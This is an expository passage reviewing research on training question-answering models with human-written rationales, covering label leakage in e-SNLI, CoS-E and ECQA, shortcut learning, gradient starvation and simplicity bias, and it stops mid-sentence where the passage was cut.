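# Reliance on gold rationales in question answering, and what happens when they are removed

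## What does it mean to train a model with gold rationales?

Question answering is the part of natural language processing in which a program answers questions asked in ordinary language. In the multiple-choice form, the program picks from a list of options. Developers usually build such a program by supervised training, in which they gather thousands of questions with known answers, called "labels", and adjust a neural network until its outputs match them. A label records which option is right but not why. In the late 2010s, researchers began paying people to write explanations, usually a sentence or two for each answer, hoping that a model would learn more from each question. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) compare this to how a person learns a task faster when someone talks it through than when they are told only whether they were right or wrong.

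Researchers use "explanation" and "rationale" interchangeably for the added text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets that contain rationales. In some, annotators only highlight words in the question, and in others they must follow a fixed structure, such as a chain of facts. The experiments on commonsense questions mostly use free-text rationales, because a question about everyday life rarely contains its own justification.

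Some models trained with gold rationales score very well when the rationale is provided. When it is removed or replaced with a machine-written one, they score worse than a model trained without rationales.

### The writer knows the answer

Researchers call reference data from human annotators "gold". A gold rationale is an explanation that a person wrote after seeing the correct answer. Hase and Bansal use "explanation" for what one collects by asking a person why a data point has its label, which the person can answer only if they know the label. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers a pair of sentences and the correct label for the pair. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers a question, its options and the right option, and asked why that option was the most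 appropriate.

A gold rationale cannot be faithfully reproduced for a question whose answer is still unknown. A company could hire somebody to work out the answer and explain it, but that person would have done the model's job. Hase and Bansal warn that a gain that comes from paying for human labelling can then be mistaken for an improvement in the model. They make an exception for interactive systems, where a person is already available. Rajani and colleagues gave a model human explanations during testing, but they called this an "unfair setting" for the same reason and reported the result only as an upper bound.

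Annotators who see the answer may also disagree with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators often explain labels somebody else assigned, and that when they doubt the label, their explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

### The datasets

Four collections carry most of the evidence, one of them in two versions.

| Dataset | Task | Options | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
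| e-SNLI (2018) | Decide how one sentence bears on another | 3 fixed labels | 549,367 training pairs, 19,666 held out |
| CoS-E v1.0 (2019) | Commonsense questions | 3 | 7,610 training questions, 950 held out |
| CoS-E v1.11 (2019) | Commonsense questions | 5 | 9,741 training questions, 1,221 held out |
| ECQA (2021) | The CoS-E v1.11 questions with new explanations | 5 | 9,741 training questions, 1,221 held out |
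| QuaRTz (2019) | Questions on how one quantity varies with another | 2 | 2,696 training questions, 1,168 held out |

e-SNLI is not question answering in the strict sense. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the premise has an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis has the adult walking off empty-handed, the label is "contradiction", and the worker's explanation runs: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense on their own, without the two sentences beside them. They graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and put the error rate a little under 10%.

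CoS-E adds explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Its quality control was lighter. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the question and write an explanation of at least four words, and Rajani and colleagues collected only one explanation per question. Some explanations were filler. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) report that "Rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation given for 119 of the 1,221 held-out questions in v1.11. They thought it fitted one of them. ECQA was an attempt to improve on this, with explanations that argue for the right option and against the wrong ones.

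One CommonsenseQA item shows how CoS-E and ECQA explanations differ. The question is "What are you waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area?" and the options are motel, chair, hospital, people and hotels, with "people" the right answer. The CoS-E explanation is "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", which only restates the question with the answer in front. The ECQA explanation opens with "People waits in a reception area", then rules out the motel, hotel, chair and hospital as things one cannot wait along with, and adds that people wait together in such places. This gives more of a reason, though not a deep one. It also discusses the right option first, an order that Sun and colleagues found throughout ECQA. They made a second version of the dataset with the sentences shuffled so that position alone would not reveal the answer.

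QuaRTz differs from the other datasets. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019) started with 400 general statements from a large body of text and had crowdworkers write questions to fit them. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and its statement is that a denser substance weighs more than an equal volume of a less dense one. Other workers then rewrote each question so that its answer switched. For example, the statement that more rain makes surfaces damper goes with a question about more rain, whose answer is "wetter land", and a question about less rain, whose answer is "drier land".

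Strictly, a QuaRTz statement is not a gold rationale, since its writer had not seen the question or the answer. Sun and colleagues use it as one anyway because it helps with the question without giving the answer away. Unlike with CoS-E and ECQA explanations, a model can also find a suitable statement for a new question by searching the 400 available, and Tafjord and colleagues built one that does this.

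### Five ways to connect question, rationale and answer

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a separate network for each of five ways of joining the input (I, the question and its options), the rationale (R) and the output (O, the answer).

| Wiring | Name | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I→O | Question-only model | Receives the question and options, learns to give the answer | Receives the same |
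| I→R | Generator | Receives the question and options, learns to write the gold rationale | Receives the same and writes a rationale of its own |
| R→O | Rationale-only model | Receives the gold rationale without the question, learns to give the answer | Needs a rationale from somewhere |
| IR→O | Rationale-input model | Receives the question, options and gold rationale, learns to give the answer | Receives the question and options, with a gold rationale, another text or nothing |
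| I→OR | Self-rationalizing model | Receives the question and options, learns to give both the answer and the gold rationale | Receives the question and options only |

The rationale-only model receives only the explanation on e-SNLI, where the labels are the same for every example. On CoS-E it also receives the answer options, since it could hardly choose among them otherwise.

A gold rationale can be used in training as a target or as part of the input. If it is a target, the model learns to produce rationales and doesn't need to be given one at test time. If it is part of the input, something else has to take its place when it is no longer supplied. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) reports a related contrast for artificial agents. Explanations helped the agents learn when used as targets, but also adding them to the input was harmful.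 The paper's tentative explanation is that an agent could then "pass through" the text it had received without learning the structure of the task. Each condition with explanations as input had only three training runs.

Sun and colleagues' rationale-input model illustrates the worry. Its input is a single stretch of text made up of the word "context" and the question, then "options" and the choices, then "explanation" and the rationale. For the reception-area question, the correct output is "people", and the CoS-E rationale begins with "People". Nothing in the input format shows that the rationale's writer already knew the answer. A model could get this item right without using anything about reception areas. When a rationale lets one predict the answer without the question, this is called label leakage.

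These setups can also be combined. Rajani and colleagues trained a language model on CoS-E to write explanations, then gave the explanations and the question to a second model that chose the answer (I→R followed by IR→O). Wiegreffe and colleagues also chained two models, but their second model received only the generated explanation, without the question.

A generated rationale is text produced by a generator that, as the term is usually understood, did not have the correct answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, separate "reasoning" models, which write from the question alone, from "rationalizing" models, which write in support of a particular answer. In one of their designs, the model writes an explanation for every option and a classifier then chooses among the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that even a generator given only the question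 must implicitly settle on an answer before it writes, because it was trained on texts that argue for one. Its rationale therefore tends to reflect a guess at the answer.

A generated rationale sometimes points to the wrong answer. For the question "Where do adults use glue sticks?" the right option is "office", and the CoS-E worker wrote "offices employ only Adults". The generator that Sun and colleagues trained on CoS-E produced a sentence about as short and confident, "glue sticks are used at school", which matches the wrong option "at school".

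All of this work used small networks. Camburu and colleagues used bidirectional LSTMs, which predate the transformer. Rajani and colleagues used BERT to choose the answers, and Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. Human-written rationales have since become less common in training. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used rationales written by GPT-3.5, because human annotation at scale is costly, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model to produce the rationale before the answer.

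### Removing the rationale and replacing it

Two tests show how much a rationale-input model depends on its gold rationales. In the removal test, the experimenter leaves out the rationale, so the input for the reception-area question ends after the five options. In the replacement test, the experimenter replaces the gold rationale with a generated rationale, a shuffled one, or one from a different question.

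Removing the rationale and replacing it can produce similar results, but they measure different things. Removal measures how well the model can answer from the question alone, though the input then also has a layout that the model may never have met in training. Replacement keeps the layout and changes what the rationale says. A model that had learned to pick whichever option the explanation favours would have no explanation to use in the removal test, but in the replacement test it would follow the new one, choosing "at school" when given the generated glue-stick sentence.

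When gold rationales are removed, the model's accuracy should be compared with that of a question-only model, which is trained without rationales. Some drop from the score with gold rationales is expected, because the model has lost information that came from someone who knew the answer. If accuracy falls to the question-only level, training with rationales has at least done no harm. A fall below that level is more serious, because a model trained without them would have done better.

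*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of replacing gold explanations with generated ones. It compares a BERT classifier without explanations, one with gold explanations in both training and testing, and one trained on gold explanations but given generated ones at test. As a useful control, a further classifier gets additional training on generated explanations before the same test. If the generated explanations were worthless, that extra training should not help the model use them. If it does help, at least part of the problem came from what the model had learned about explanations from its gold training.

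### Shortcuts

A rule that reads the answer off the explanation would be what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or different conditions. Its plainest example is an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but actually detects grass. This works nearly as well as detecting cows because most photographs of cows have grass in them, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

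A model that relies on a shortcut still does well on new examples of the same kind, unlike an overfitted model, which fits its training examples too closely to do so. For instance, a model that relies on grass in its training photographs does well on new photographs that also contain grass. Similarly, held-out questions with human explanations cannot reveal that a model takes its answers from the explanations, because people who knew the answers wrote those explanations too. The problem shows only when conditions change, as they do when someone asks the model a new question that has no such explanation.

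A model trained on gold rationales can reach high accuracy either by using the explanation to understand the question or by using it instead of the question. To choose between the feathers and the bricks, a model has to apply the general statement about density to the particular boxes, which it can't do without the question. For the reception area, the word "People" at the start of the explanation is enough to pick the answer. High accuracy alone doesn't show which way a model uses the explanation, so that still has to be tested.

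## How much of the answer does a human-written explanation give away?

Training a rationale-only model and counting its correct answers shows how often an explanation gives away its answer, as the word "People" does for the reception area. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with T5-Base on three datasets. They also trained the same network in the other arrangements, so their scores can be compared directly.

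| Dataset | Guessing | Question only | Explanation only | Question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 33% | 90.95% | 97.67% | 98.72% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 33% | 69.16% | 84.84% | 90.42% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 20% | 61.75% | 68.63% | 80.84% |

On all three datasets, models predicted the answer better from the explanation alone than from the question alone. On e-SNLI, a model that already had the explanation gained only about one point when it was also given the two sentences it was supposed to judge.

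### Wording that gives away the label in e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues had already found this in 2018 with an older kind of network. Their classifier read only the explanation and chose the right label for 96.83% of the test pairs, while a similar network that read only the sentence pair was right for 84.01%. They didn't regard this as a problem, because they wanted to build a system that writes an explanation first and then derives the label from it, and the result suggested that the second step would work.

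The phrasing of an explanation is usually enough to reveal the label, even when the explanation doesn't name it. Some workers had filled in stock sentences, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs, "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one, and had workers redo the matches, which made up 11% of the total.

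That removed explanations that merely copied out both sentences, but the others still contain phrasing that reveals the label. "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother" belongs to a neutral pair, and "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" to an entailment. A reader can label both correctly without seeing either pair. A single word isn't always enough, since the explanation about the man with the stick also contains "implies" and its label is contradiction. Its ending, "so it is not empty-handed", reveals the label instead. Because e-SNLI has the same three labels throughout, a phrase that a model learns from one pair helps it with thousands of others.

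An explanation doesn't have to give away the answer. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why it contradicts the claim that there is no person in the park. Someone who read only the explanation couldn't tell which label it supported. But asking for self-contained explanations favours wording that reveals the label.

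The annotation rules also differed by label. Before writing an explanation, each worker highlighted the words that mattered. Workers had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction, while for neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that the highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones, so the amount of highlighting gives some indication of the label. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on only the highlighted words and its accuracy on e-SNLI came close to 100%, which they said was probably due to label leakage.

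Those two results concern highlights, and the rules affect the written explanations less directly. Workers had to reuse at least half of their highlighted words, so an explanation for a neutral pair contains words from the hypothesis. Hypotheses themselves contain clues to the label. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model given only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly 67% of the time, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "friends" and "old" in neutral pairs. Some of these clues probably carry over into the explanations, but it is unclear how much of the 96.83% they account for.

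### Naming the answer in CoS-E

In CoS-E the options change with every question, so no phrase can signal the same answer across the dataset. An explanation has to point to one of the options listed with its question. Rajani and colleagues tested how much explanations do this by giving BERT different parts of the human annotation in both training and testing. These are their results on v1.0, where guessing would score 33%.

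| What the model received besides the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words from the question | 53.0% |
| The question | 63.8% |
| The question and explanations that share no word with any option | 67.6% |
| The question and its highlighted words | 70.0% |
| The explanation | 84.5% |
| The question and the explanation | 89.8% |

Adding the explanation to the question raised accuracy by 26 points, while adding the question to the explanation raised it by about five. The same workers also chose highlights, knowing the answer, but could only mark words already in the question. The highlights raised accuracy by six points, so most of the explanation's benefit came from what the workers wrote themselves.

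Rajani and colleagues found the correct option in 58% of the human-written explanations. When they used only explanations that shared no word with any option, about 23% of them, the gain over the question-only model shrank from 26 points to about four. They reasonably took the remaining gain as evidence that explanations supply something beyond a mention of the answer. It is a small part of the original gain, though a model with fewer explanations to learn from would probably have done worse anyway.

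An explanation can also give the answer away by paraphrasing it. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Wiegreffe and colleagues use this example to argue that people write explanations to go with a question, and that a model which cannot see the question is doing a different and less natural task. Their scores support this for CoS-E v1.11, where adding the question to the explanation raised the score by 12 points. In the hamburger example, though, "a good time" is close enough to "have fun" that most people could choose the answer without the question.

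The explanations in v1.11 give away less of the answer than those in v1.0, partly because each v1.11 question has five options. They are also shorter, averaging about seven words compared with nearly thirteen, and they include the repeated filler about rivers and valleys.

### What people can work out from the explanation

Rajani and colleagues also asked people to choose an answer after reading only the explanation. People chose correctly 52% of the time, compared with 84.5% for BERT on the same task. BERT had trained on 7,610 of these explanations, so it could learn patterns in phrasing that a person who reads a few would miss.

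Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 questions from the five-option version. Three people tried to choose the answer from each explanation alone, and they could also answer "can't say". The majority vote was correct for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA explanations.

In a second study, on 120 questions, they showed people everything, including the correct answer, and asked whether each explanation leaked it, either by stating it or by giving it away when simply combined with the question. The raters thought that 43.3% of CoS-E explanations and 83.3% of ECQA explanations did. These figures are reassuringly close to those from the first study, but the ratings are noisy. Agreement between raters was only 0.30 for CoS-E and 0.26 for ECQA, compared with 0.73 in the guessing study, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When Sun and colleagues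 later had people rate the same human explanations beside machine-written ones, the figures were 51.67% for CoS-E and, again higher, 89.17% for ECQA.

ECQA explanations were also more informative than CoS-E explanations. In the first round of this study, raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. Sun and colleagues then wrote dummy explanations that only restated the question and its answer, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." They asked people which version they would use to explain the answer to someone without the necessary knowledge, such as a child. For CoS-E, people rejected both the dummy and the real explanation in 92% of cases. For ECQA, they preferred the real explanation in 73% of cases and the dummy in 9%.

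An explanation can therefore leak the answer, supply knowledge, do both or do neither. A member of Sun's team sorted all 1,221 held-out CoS-E v1.11 explanations by these two properties. Three team members checked a sample of 100, with agreement of 0.84 on leakage and 0.65 on background knowledge.

| Leaks the answer? | Background knowledge? | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 4.83% (59) | What would no longer be true of a basketball with a hole in it? (full of air): "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." |
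| Yes | Yes | 6.72% (82) | In which Spanish-speaking North American country can you get great coffee? (mexico): "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." |
| No | No | 43.65% (533) | Why would someone like a large house? (lots of space): "This word is most relevant" |
| Yes | No | 44.80% (547) | Where will you find a cheap book? (discount store): "discount shop retail shop" |

Just over half of the explanations leak the answer, and most of those contain no background knowledge. Nearly as many neither leak the answer nor contain background knowledge. Only 141 explanations contain background knowledge, a much smaller share than the 30% that the crowdworkers reported, and 82 of those 141 also leak the answer.

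The sorting probably understates what a model can pick up. A model that got all 629 leaking questions right and guessed on the rest would score about 61%, yet the rationale-only T5 scored 68.63% on this set. Some of the difference may come from the options, if certain kinds are right more often whatever the question. Some may come from explanations that a person would not count as leaking. For example, the basketball explanation is in the "no leak" group, but it starts with "Air", and only the option "full of air" contains that word.

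Leakage also depends on who writes the explanations and for what task. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies a check based on Sun and colleagues' work to a newer set of human explanations, looking for words that refer to the label, such as "addicted" where the label is "addiction". Such words appear in 5.6% of explanations in the expert-annotated test data and 8% in the novice-annotated data, far below the 58% of CoS-E v1.0 explanations that contain the correct answer. However, a search for label words would miss most of the leakage in e-SNLI, where a phrase like "does not imply" is enough to reveal the label.

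### The order of sentences in ECQA

ECQA explanations discuss the wrong options as well as the correct one, so a model can't simply choose the option that the text mentions. It could follow the argument to see which option the text supports, but the correct option always comes first, so choosing the first option mentioned is much easier. A model that did this would do very well without distinguishing "people waits in a reception area" from "you can't wait along with a motel".

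To find out whether models use this cue, Sun and colleagues ran experiments with their shuffled version of ECQA, which reorders the sentences in each explanation but leaves them intact. They trained T5-Base on explanations in the original order and tested it on both versions, then trained other models on shuffled explanations for comparison. They also varied how many of the 9,741 training questions came with an explanation. The rest had only the question and its options.

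| Training questions with an explanation | Trained on original order, tested on original | Trained on original order, tested on shuffled | Trained on shuffled, tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.94% | 76.66% | 86.35% |
| 10% | 96.56% | 73.46% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 97.21% | 70.02% | 94.70% |
| 30% | 97.46% | 66.91% | 95.52% |
| 100% | 97.79% | 76.33% | 96.56% |

With explanations for only 5% of the questions (fewer than 500), the model trained on the original sentence order scored 93.94%. Shuffling the sentences in the test explanations lowered its score by 17 points. The sentences themselves were unchanged, so the model had been getting part of the answer from their position alone.

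Shuffling can make an explanation harder to follow, since a sentence that opens with "These" may now come before whatever it refers to, but that can't account for the whole drop. A model trained on shuffled explanations scored 86.35% on the same shuffled test (last column), almost ten points more than the model trained on the original order. If anything, the test understates the reliance on position, because a random shuffle of a three-sentence explanation leaves the original first sentence in front one time in three.

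Training the model on more explanations in their original order at first widened the gap between its accuracy on ordered and shuffled text. As the share of explanations used rose from 5% to 30%, accuracy on the original order rose by less than four points, while accuracy on shuffled text fell by almost ten. Accuracy on shuffled text recovered somewhat at 100%, but that figure comes from a single run, while the others are averages over three random selections of questions. Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling ECQA explanations before training on them. Shuffling removes the position cue but leaves the others, and a model trained on all the explanations in shuffled form still reached 96.56% accuracy.

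Researchers now look for the same kind of cue in reasoning traces, the long reasoning that current models write before they answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) divides a trace into segments and marks the earliest one that states the correct answer. For problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, a program can search for the number. Where an answer could take several forms, another language model marks the segment. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar detector to discard the points at which a trace has already revealed the answer, then calculates how much the trace helps a second model. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models which can see the answer tend to state it early, much as the ECQA writers did.

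### Why leakage is not always a defect

Sun and colleagues say it is natural for an explanation to lead explicitly to the right answer, and that this leakage doesn't make it less useful to a person. They asked about leakage because an explanation can look good merely by mentioning the answer, without any reasoning behind it. In research on highlighted rationales, leading to the answer counts as a merit. Carton, Rathore and Tan describe a standard measure called sufficiency, which is high when a model that sees only the highlighted words is about as confident in its prediction as when it sees the full text.

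Removing the leak can also ruin the explanation. The sentence about Mexican coffee gives away the answer by naming Mexico, but without "Mexico" it contains nothing relevant. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe that the revealing and informative parts of an explanation are usually entangled, and that simply masking the revealing words doesn't work. They propose scoring an explanation by what it contributes beyond the leak.

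Their method first trains a small network to predict the answer from the explanation, and identifies the words on which its predictions depend. The idea is that a small network can't learn to reason, so it will latch on to giveaways. A second model then rewrites those words to suit other answers, while the correct answer stays the same. Finally, an evaluator trains on the original and rewritten versions together, under a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them. The score is the average of

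log p(answer | question, explanation) − log p(answer | question),

where the first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model that sees no explanation. It measures how much the explanation raises the probability of the right answer once the giveaways have stopped being useful.

Jiang and colleagues applied this measure to the CommonsenseQA questions and compared it with a simpler one, the gain in accuracy from giving a model the explanation as well as the question.

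| Explanation | RORA score | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 1.30 | 42.5 points |
| ECQA with a sentence stating the answer | 1.33 | 43.2 points |
| CoS-E | 0.398 | 23.5 points |
| The question and answer rewritten as a statement | 0.325 | 40.2 points |
| A sentence stating the answer | 0.025 | 43.2 points |

Adding the answer to an ECQA explanation hardly changes its RORA score, so this measure doesn't penalize a good explanation for including the answer. A bare statement of the answer scores almost nothing, and CoS-E explanations score only slightly higher than a reworded question. RORA depends on finding the right words to rewrite and doesn't check whether an explanation is true, but it ranks ECQA above CoS-E, as human raters do. By contrast, the bare answer improves accuracy slightly more than the ECQA explanation does, so training a model only for accuracy doesn't favor the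 explanation.

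## Why would training favour the explanation over the question?

A model that answers multiple-choice questions gives each option a probability, and training changes the model's weights to raise the probability of the right one. Most training does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the right option. The loss depends only on p, so a model that copies "People" from the explanation has the same loss as one that uses information about what happens in reception areas, if both give "People" the same probability.

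The loss also determines how much a model learns from each question. A network computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for each score (the slope that sets the direction and size of the next change) is the option's current probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. An untrained model with five options gives the right one a probability of 0.20, so the error on it is 0.80. Suppose that explanations point to the right option 97% of the time, and that the model has learned to give whichever option they point to a probability of 0.97. When the explanation is right, the error on the right option falls to 0.03, and the errors on the four wrong options shrink in the same proportion, from 0.20 each to 0.0075. Changes to the part of the network that reads the question scale with these errors, so that part now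 learns from about 1/27 of the original signal.

Learning to use the question first would not stop a model from learning to use the explanation. A model that answered from the question and was right 57% of the time would still have an error of 0.43 even on the questions it got right, which leaves plenty of signal for learning to use the explanation.

### The easier cue comes first

Finding the option that shares a word with the explanation is simpler than working out what people wait alongside in a reception area. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar difference using two versions of each question about a passage of text. In the easy version, a shortcut was enough, such as picking the only date in the passage when the question began with "when". In the hard version, the passage contained other dates and the model had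 to recognise a paraphrase. BERT reached a score of 90% on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. It also needed only 96 units of its last layer to reach 91% on the easy questions, compared with 384 for the hard ones.

When Lai and colleagues mixed easy and hard versions of the questions in training, performance on the easy ones rose first in every setting. If 90% of the training questions were easy, the gap between easy and hard usually stayed wide for the rest of training. BiDAF, an older network, scored 69% on hard questions after training only on hard ones, but 55% when 90% of its training questions were easy. Lai and colleagues suspect that the few unsolved questions have too little effect on the weights once the model has learned the trick. Some of the drop may also come from training on a tenth as many hard questions.

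The name for this effect, "gradient starvation", comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a class where one feature appears in every example and another in only some. The common feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a general definition. If s₁ is the strength of one feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to another, the first starves the second when

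dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, when strengthening the first feature leaves the network responding less to the second. The paper proves that this happens when two features overlap across the examples and one is stronger. The proof covers two features, two classes and networks so wide that their output is almost linear in their weights. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) makes a similar argument for transformers, in which easily learned syntactic patterns dominate the gradient and slow the learning of meaning.

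One experiment in *Gradient Starvation* closely resembles training on gold rationales. A network sorts handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), and each digit has a colour that matches its label in 80% or 90% of the training images. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can't score above 75%. This makes colour more accurate than shape, and it is also easier to use. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training, but only 23.7% on a test where colour matched the label 10% of the time. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

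The same paper discusses a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Like gold rationales, the arrows come from someone who already knew the answer. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, there is almost no error left for it to learn chess from.

### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates what even an ideal predictor would do, though it does not model any real network. Suppose the explanation points to the right option 97% of the time and the question does so 57% of the time. These figures are close to what Sun and colleagues measured for T5-Base with ECQA explanations and with the question alone. Suppose also that the two go wrong independently and that their errors are spread evenly across the four wrong options.

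For the question about where adults use glue sticks, say that the explanation points to "office" and the question to "at school". Either the explanation is right and the question happens to point to that particular wrong option, or the other way round:

- "office" is right: 0.97 × (0.43 / 4) = 0.1043
- "at school" is right: 0.57 × (0.03 / 4) = 0.0043

When the explanation and the question point to different answers, the odds are about 24 to 1 in favour of the explanation. These odds are the same for every such disagreement, so the ideal predictor always follows the explanation and scores 97%, and it would score the same if it ignored the question.

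If this predictor then receives explanations that are right only 45% of the time, roughly the accuracy that Sun and colleagues found when models had to work with generated rationales, it still follows them and scores 45%. That is 12 points worse than using the question alone. If it instead trains on explanations of this quality, the same calculation gives 0.0484 for the explanation and 0.0784 for the question. These are odds of about 1.6 to 1 for the question, so the predictor follows the question and scores 57%. Training switches from favouring the explanation to favouring the question at the point where the two are equally reliable.

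| Explanations in training | Explanations at test | What the predictor follows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% right | 97% right | Explanation | 97% |
| 97% right | 45% right | Explanation | 45% |
| 97% right | None, nothing learned from the question | Nothing | 20% |
| 97% right | None, question fully learned | Question | 57% |
| 45% right | 45% right | Question | 57% |

Two of the rows describe the same training followed by removal of the explanation, yet they differ by 37 points. During training, the question never changes the predictor's choice, but it does affect how confident the predictor should be: very confident when the question and explanation agree, and slightly less when they don't. Without any explanation, learning from the question lowers the average loss from 1.61 to 1.28. Once the predictor has learned to follow the explanation, the question lowers the loss only from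 0.176 to 0.154, about a fourteenth as much. The 37-point difference depends on whether the model learns to make this small improvement, because a model that hasn't learned to use the question can only guess when the explanation is removed.

Ignoring the question is therefore an optimal way to choose answers on data like the training data, so more training on such data wouldn't correct it. Accuracy falls only when the distribution of explanations changes. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish this situation, where the best predictor for the training data uses the shortcut, from one where another feature already determines the label perfectly. They study the second situation, where a model has no statistical reason to use the shortcut.

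### Does the model learn from the question anyway?

A real network may learn even less from the question than the ideal predictor would. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets with one easy feature and many harder ones. They defined difficulty as the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. Networks trained on these data relied entirely on the easy feature. Scrambling all the harder features didn't change the networks' predictions, even with 249 harder features. The networks still relied on the easy feature when it was right only 95% of the time and each harder feature was always right. They then scored about 95%, though they reached 100% when trained without the easy feature.

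Puli and colleagues found something similar in a model with no hidden layers. One input matched the label exactly, and another matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The model got every training example right, yet scored below 40% on data where the larger input usually disagreed with the label. It had used the larger input for most training examples and memorised random noise to fit the rest. They trace this to cross-entropy training, which tends to separate the classes using the smallest weights it can, and so favours a large input because it needs only a small weight.

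If a model knew more than T5-Base and could answer nearly every question unaided, the odds in the worked example would no longer favour the explanation, but the model might still rely on it because it is easier to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish "predictivity", how reliably a feature indicates the label, from "availability", how easily a network can extract it. In their experiments, networks could prefer a feature that was 85% reliable to one that was 90% reliable if the less reliable feature's signal was 64 times as large. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises, so the two properties aren't fully independent in practice. A gold explanation is usually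 both more predictive and more available than the question.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks keep using complex features when the simple ones are informative for only some groups of examples. This suggests that a model trained on CoS-E should learn more from the question than one trained on ECQA, because nearly half of the explanations in CoS-E neither leak the answer nor add knowledge.

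The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a model's complexity and how well it fits the data. A network adopts a complex feature only when the better fit outweighs the extra complexity, which becomes more likely as the data grow. By this reasoning, once the explanation is available, a network would need about fourteen times as much data for the question in the worked example to be worth learning.

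*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) provides the strongest counterexample. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and varied how often the largest number alone gave the right answer. When this shortcut was right half of the time, no better than chance, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the true rule. When it was right 90% of the time, 23 of 30 did. Their proposed explanation starts from the same shrinking gradients. Once the shortcut works, the examples it gets right contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the exceptions dominate it. By the end of training, the exceptions produced about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples. Among one-layer networks, 10 of 30 learned the rule without a useful shortcut, but none did when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

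The same happens on a smaller scale in the worked example, where the 3% of questions with misleading explanations supply about half of the remaining pull towards using the question. But the conditions are less favourable than in Chou and Hoang's task, because there are fewer exceptions and the question gives T5-Base no exact rule for resolving them. Their networks also went through the data 15,000 times, far more than is usual when adapting a pretrained language model. Gradient starvation therefore makes a model likely to learn little from the question, but doesn't guarantee it.

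### What a generated explanation can add

If the gold explanation supplied the answer, a generated one might seem a natural replacement, but its writer has only the question to work from. A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, says that no computation on X can increase the information it contains about Y:

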